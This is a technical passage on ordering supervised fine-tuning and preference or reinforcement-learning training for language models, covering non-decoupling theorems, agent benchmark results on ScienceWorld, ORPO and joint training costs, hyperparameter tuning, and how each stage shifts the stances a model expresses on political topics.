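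The win rates strongly support joint training when the SFT and preference datasets have different aims. Here the SFT data were general instructions answered by GPT-4, and the preference data concerned helpful and harmless chat. Preference pairs that correct an agent's mistakes on the tasks it learned in SFT should conflict with that training much less, though these experiments don't test this prediction.

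### What the "non-decoupling" theorems prove

Niu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *On the Non-decoupling of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning in Post-training*, make a broader claim, that neither order lets a developer separate the stages without losing earlier performance. Their first theorem assumes that SFT reproduces the distribution of its data exactly and that reinforcement learning then finds the ideal solution to its own objective. The SFT loss afterward equals the loss before plus

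$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\log Z(x) - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_y[r(x,y)]\right]$$

where $Z(x)$ is the average of $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ over the SFT model's answers. This term can't be negative, because the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average. DPO has the same ideal solution, so the result applies to it too.

The halving step shows how such a drop in performance can occur. Suppose that the SFT data contain "18" 61% of the time and "36" 39% of the time, and the model matches them. Its SFT loss at this step is 0.67. With a reward of 1 for "18", 0 for "36", and β = 0.5, the model would ideally write "18" 92% of the time. The SFT loss then rises to 1.04 because the model has stopped imitating the mistakes in its data, even though it has become much better at mathematics.

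If all the answers to a prompt in the SFT data earn the same reward, the extra term is zero and the SFT loss doesn't rise, so the theorem doesn't prove that the SFT loss must rise. A higher SFT loss is harmful only when the examples contain something worth keeping that the reward doesn't measure, such as a clear style or knowledge of other subjects.

The second theorem concerns SFT after reinforcement learning. It assumes that SFT moves the model at least some minimum distance and that, near the model that reinforcement learning produced, reward falls in proportion to the distance from it. These assumptions almost immediately imply that SFT lowers reward, but they needn't hold. For example, the KL penalty keeps the model that writes "18" 92% of the time from reaching 100%, and SFT on correct solutions could bring it closer.

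The experiment used Qwen3-0.6B and a dataset of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. When GRPO followed SFT, the SFT loss rose sharply and ended higher than the original model's. When SFT followed GRPO, accuracy ended at about 67%, below the original model's 69%. The second result is more worrying, because accuracy directly measures performance on the task. But the task requires only a single label, so the experiment provides little evidence about solutions with many steps.

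### An agent that got worse after preference training

Preference training after SFT can also lower the score it is meant to raise. In *Beyond Policy Optimization*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of elementary science experiments that gives a score only at the end.

| Training | Familiar kinds of task | New kinds of task |
|---|---|---|
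| SFT | 76.29% | 77.73% |
| SFT, then DPO | 73.71% | 73.46% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 69.93% | 64.43% |
| The researchers' method | 83.16% | 85.15% |

Their own method continues with supervised training. It introduces longer and harder synthetic tasks, then fine-tunes the agent on its own successful attempts at tasks. They attribute the decline under DPO and GRPO to the late reward, which gives the agent too little information about which of its many actions mattered.

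The decline under DPO is small enough that it could be partly due to chance. The percentages are consistent with tests of 194 and 211 tasks. If so, the agent completed five fewer tasks on the first test and nine fewer on the second after DPO. The 13-point loss under GRPO on new tasks is harder to attribute to chance. The team also ran these baselines to compare with its own method, and researchers often tune such baselines less carefully.

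In the same paper, however, ETO, which contrasts successful trajectories with failed ones, raised a weaker SFT agent from 68.04% to 76.29% on the familiar tasks and from 72.04% to 77.25% on the new ones. Preference training with a late reward can therefore work on ScienceWorld, although it did not help an agent that had already reached the higher level through better SFT data.

A developer who tests the SFT model and keeps it can discard the preference stage if it makes the agent worse, which joint training doesn't allow.

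### Merging the stages

ORPO, which Hong, Lee and Thorne introduced in 2024, removes the boundary by training on preference pairs from the start. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(y_w) - \lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{\text{odds}(y_w)}{\text{odds}(y_l)}\right), \qquad \text{odds}(y)=\frac{p(y)}{1-p(y)}$$

Here $p(y)$ is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, which corrects for length as SimPO does. The first term trains the model to imitate the preferred answer, which also keeps that answer from becoming less likely. The second term raises the odds of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. If the preferred answer has $p = 0.5$ and the rejected one $p = 0.4$, their odds are 1 and 0.67, and the odds ratio is 1.5.

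ORPO has no reference model, so each pair takes six units. Running SFT on the preferred answer and then DPO on the pair takes 3 + 8 = 11 units. Merging the stages saves about 45% of the computation for one pass over the same pairs, or a third if the reference scores are already stored. This comparison counts passes rather than time, and doesn't account for how many passes each method needs to reach the same quality. Fernando and colleagues also object that methods of this kind restrict the use of different datasets for the two goals. A developer with 80,000 solutions and a few hundred pairs can't use most of the solutions in an ORPO loss, because they have no rejected counterpart.

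Similar work merges SFT with reinforcement learning. According to *UFT*, SFT is efficient and suits small models but can lead to overfitting, while reinforcement learning generalizes better but depends heavily on a strong base model. *UFT* combines them in one process, so that the model explores solutions while still receiving supervision. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose another single-stage method in *SRFT*. In their analysis, SFT shifts a model's probabilities broadly and reinforcement learning changes them selectively, which agrees with what Meng and colleagues found when they compared trained models with their base model.

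That difference is a reason to be careful about merging supervised and preference training from the start when the pairs cover only selected steps. A trainer can find an agent's critical steps only once the agent is competent at the routine ones. Pairs from the pretrained model would mostly concern errors that ordinary examples could have fixed.

A compromise would be to run SFT first, collect pairs from the resulting model's failures, and then alternate between those pairs and some of the original SFT examples, as ALRIGHT does. This would keep the selection of steps and reduce forgetting. The extra SFT updates take three units each, so they would add little to what collecting the pairs already requires.

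### Tuning one stage or two

A developer rarely gets the settings right the first time, so the number of trial runs can matter more than the cost of each one. If each stage has five plausible settings, tuning SFT first and then tuning preference training from the best SFT model takes ten runs. Trying every combination takes five SFT runs and 25 preference runs, plus five separate datasets if the pairs come from each SFT model's own failures.

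The shorter procedure assumes that the best SFT model is also the best starting point for preference training. Feng and Yang checked this on a small scale by starting DPO after three epochs of SFT (an epoch is one pass over the data) and after nine. The later start was better by 0.28 points, again with one run of each. They had already chosen the learning rate and then β, and neither made much difference.

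Joint training has fewer stages to tune, but both kinds of update have to share settings. Raghavendra and colleagues used a learning rate ten times as high for SFT as for preference training. ALRIGHT uses one learning rate for both, and the developer also has to choose $\lambda$. MAXRIGHT needs the best achievable value of each loss, which Fernando and colleagues estimated by training on each loss separately. This adds two runs, but a developer can reuse the values with other choices of $\lambda$.

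### Which stage sets a model's values

How training is divided between the two stages also affects which opinions a model expresses. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed Llama and Qwen models through both stages and repeatedly asked them 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing. The researchers define a model's values on a topic as the average probabilities of these stances, which is narrow but easy to measure.

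SFT changed the model's answers quickly, and how they changed depended on the training data. When a three-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the share of its answers about immigration that were neutral rose by 38 percentage points. Most of that change came within the first 9% of training. SFT on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, left the neutral share almost unchanged and raised the supportive share by 15 points.

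Preference training on UltraFeedback, a standard dataset, usually had a smaller effect. The table gives the change in the probability of a supportive answer, in percentage points.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +5 | +7 | +11 |
| Immigration | +11 | +2 | +18 |
| Climate change | +20 | +1 | +27 |

Bhatia and colleagues describe these changes as minimal. That is fair for DPO, which never changed the share of any stance by more than 13 points, but less so for SimPO, which shifted stances on climate change more than Alpaca shifted those on immigration.

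The changes are generally small, they argue, because the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets express similar values. Raters may choose one answer because it is clearer or more complete, even though both take the same position on immigration. Training on such a pair does little to change the model's position.

Pairs at selected steps usually contain even less contrast of this kind. The two versions of step three differ in one number, and a pair of tool calls may differ in one search term. A developer who relies on such pairs should therefore expect the SFT data to determine most of the model's opinions, and should choose the data with that in mind. Preference training can still change values when the pairs are built for that purpose. Bhatia and colleagues trained models on synthetic pairs whose two answers expressed clearly different values. They found that this changed the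 models' stances, and that different algorithms produced different results from the same pairs.
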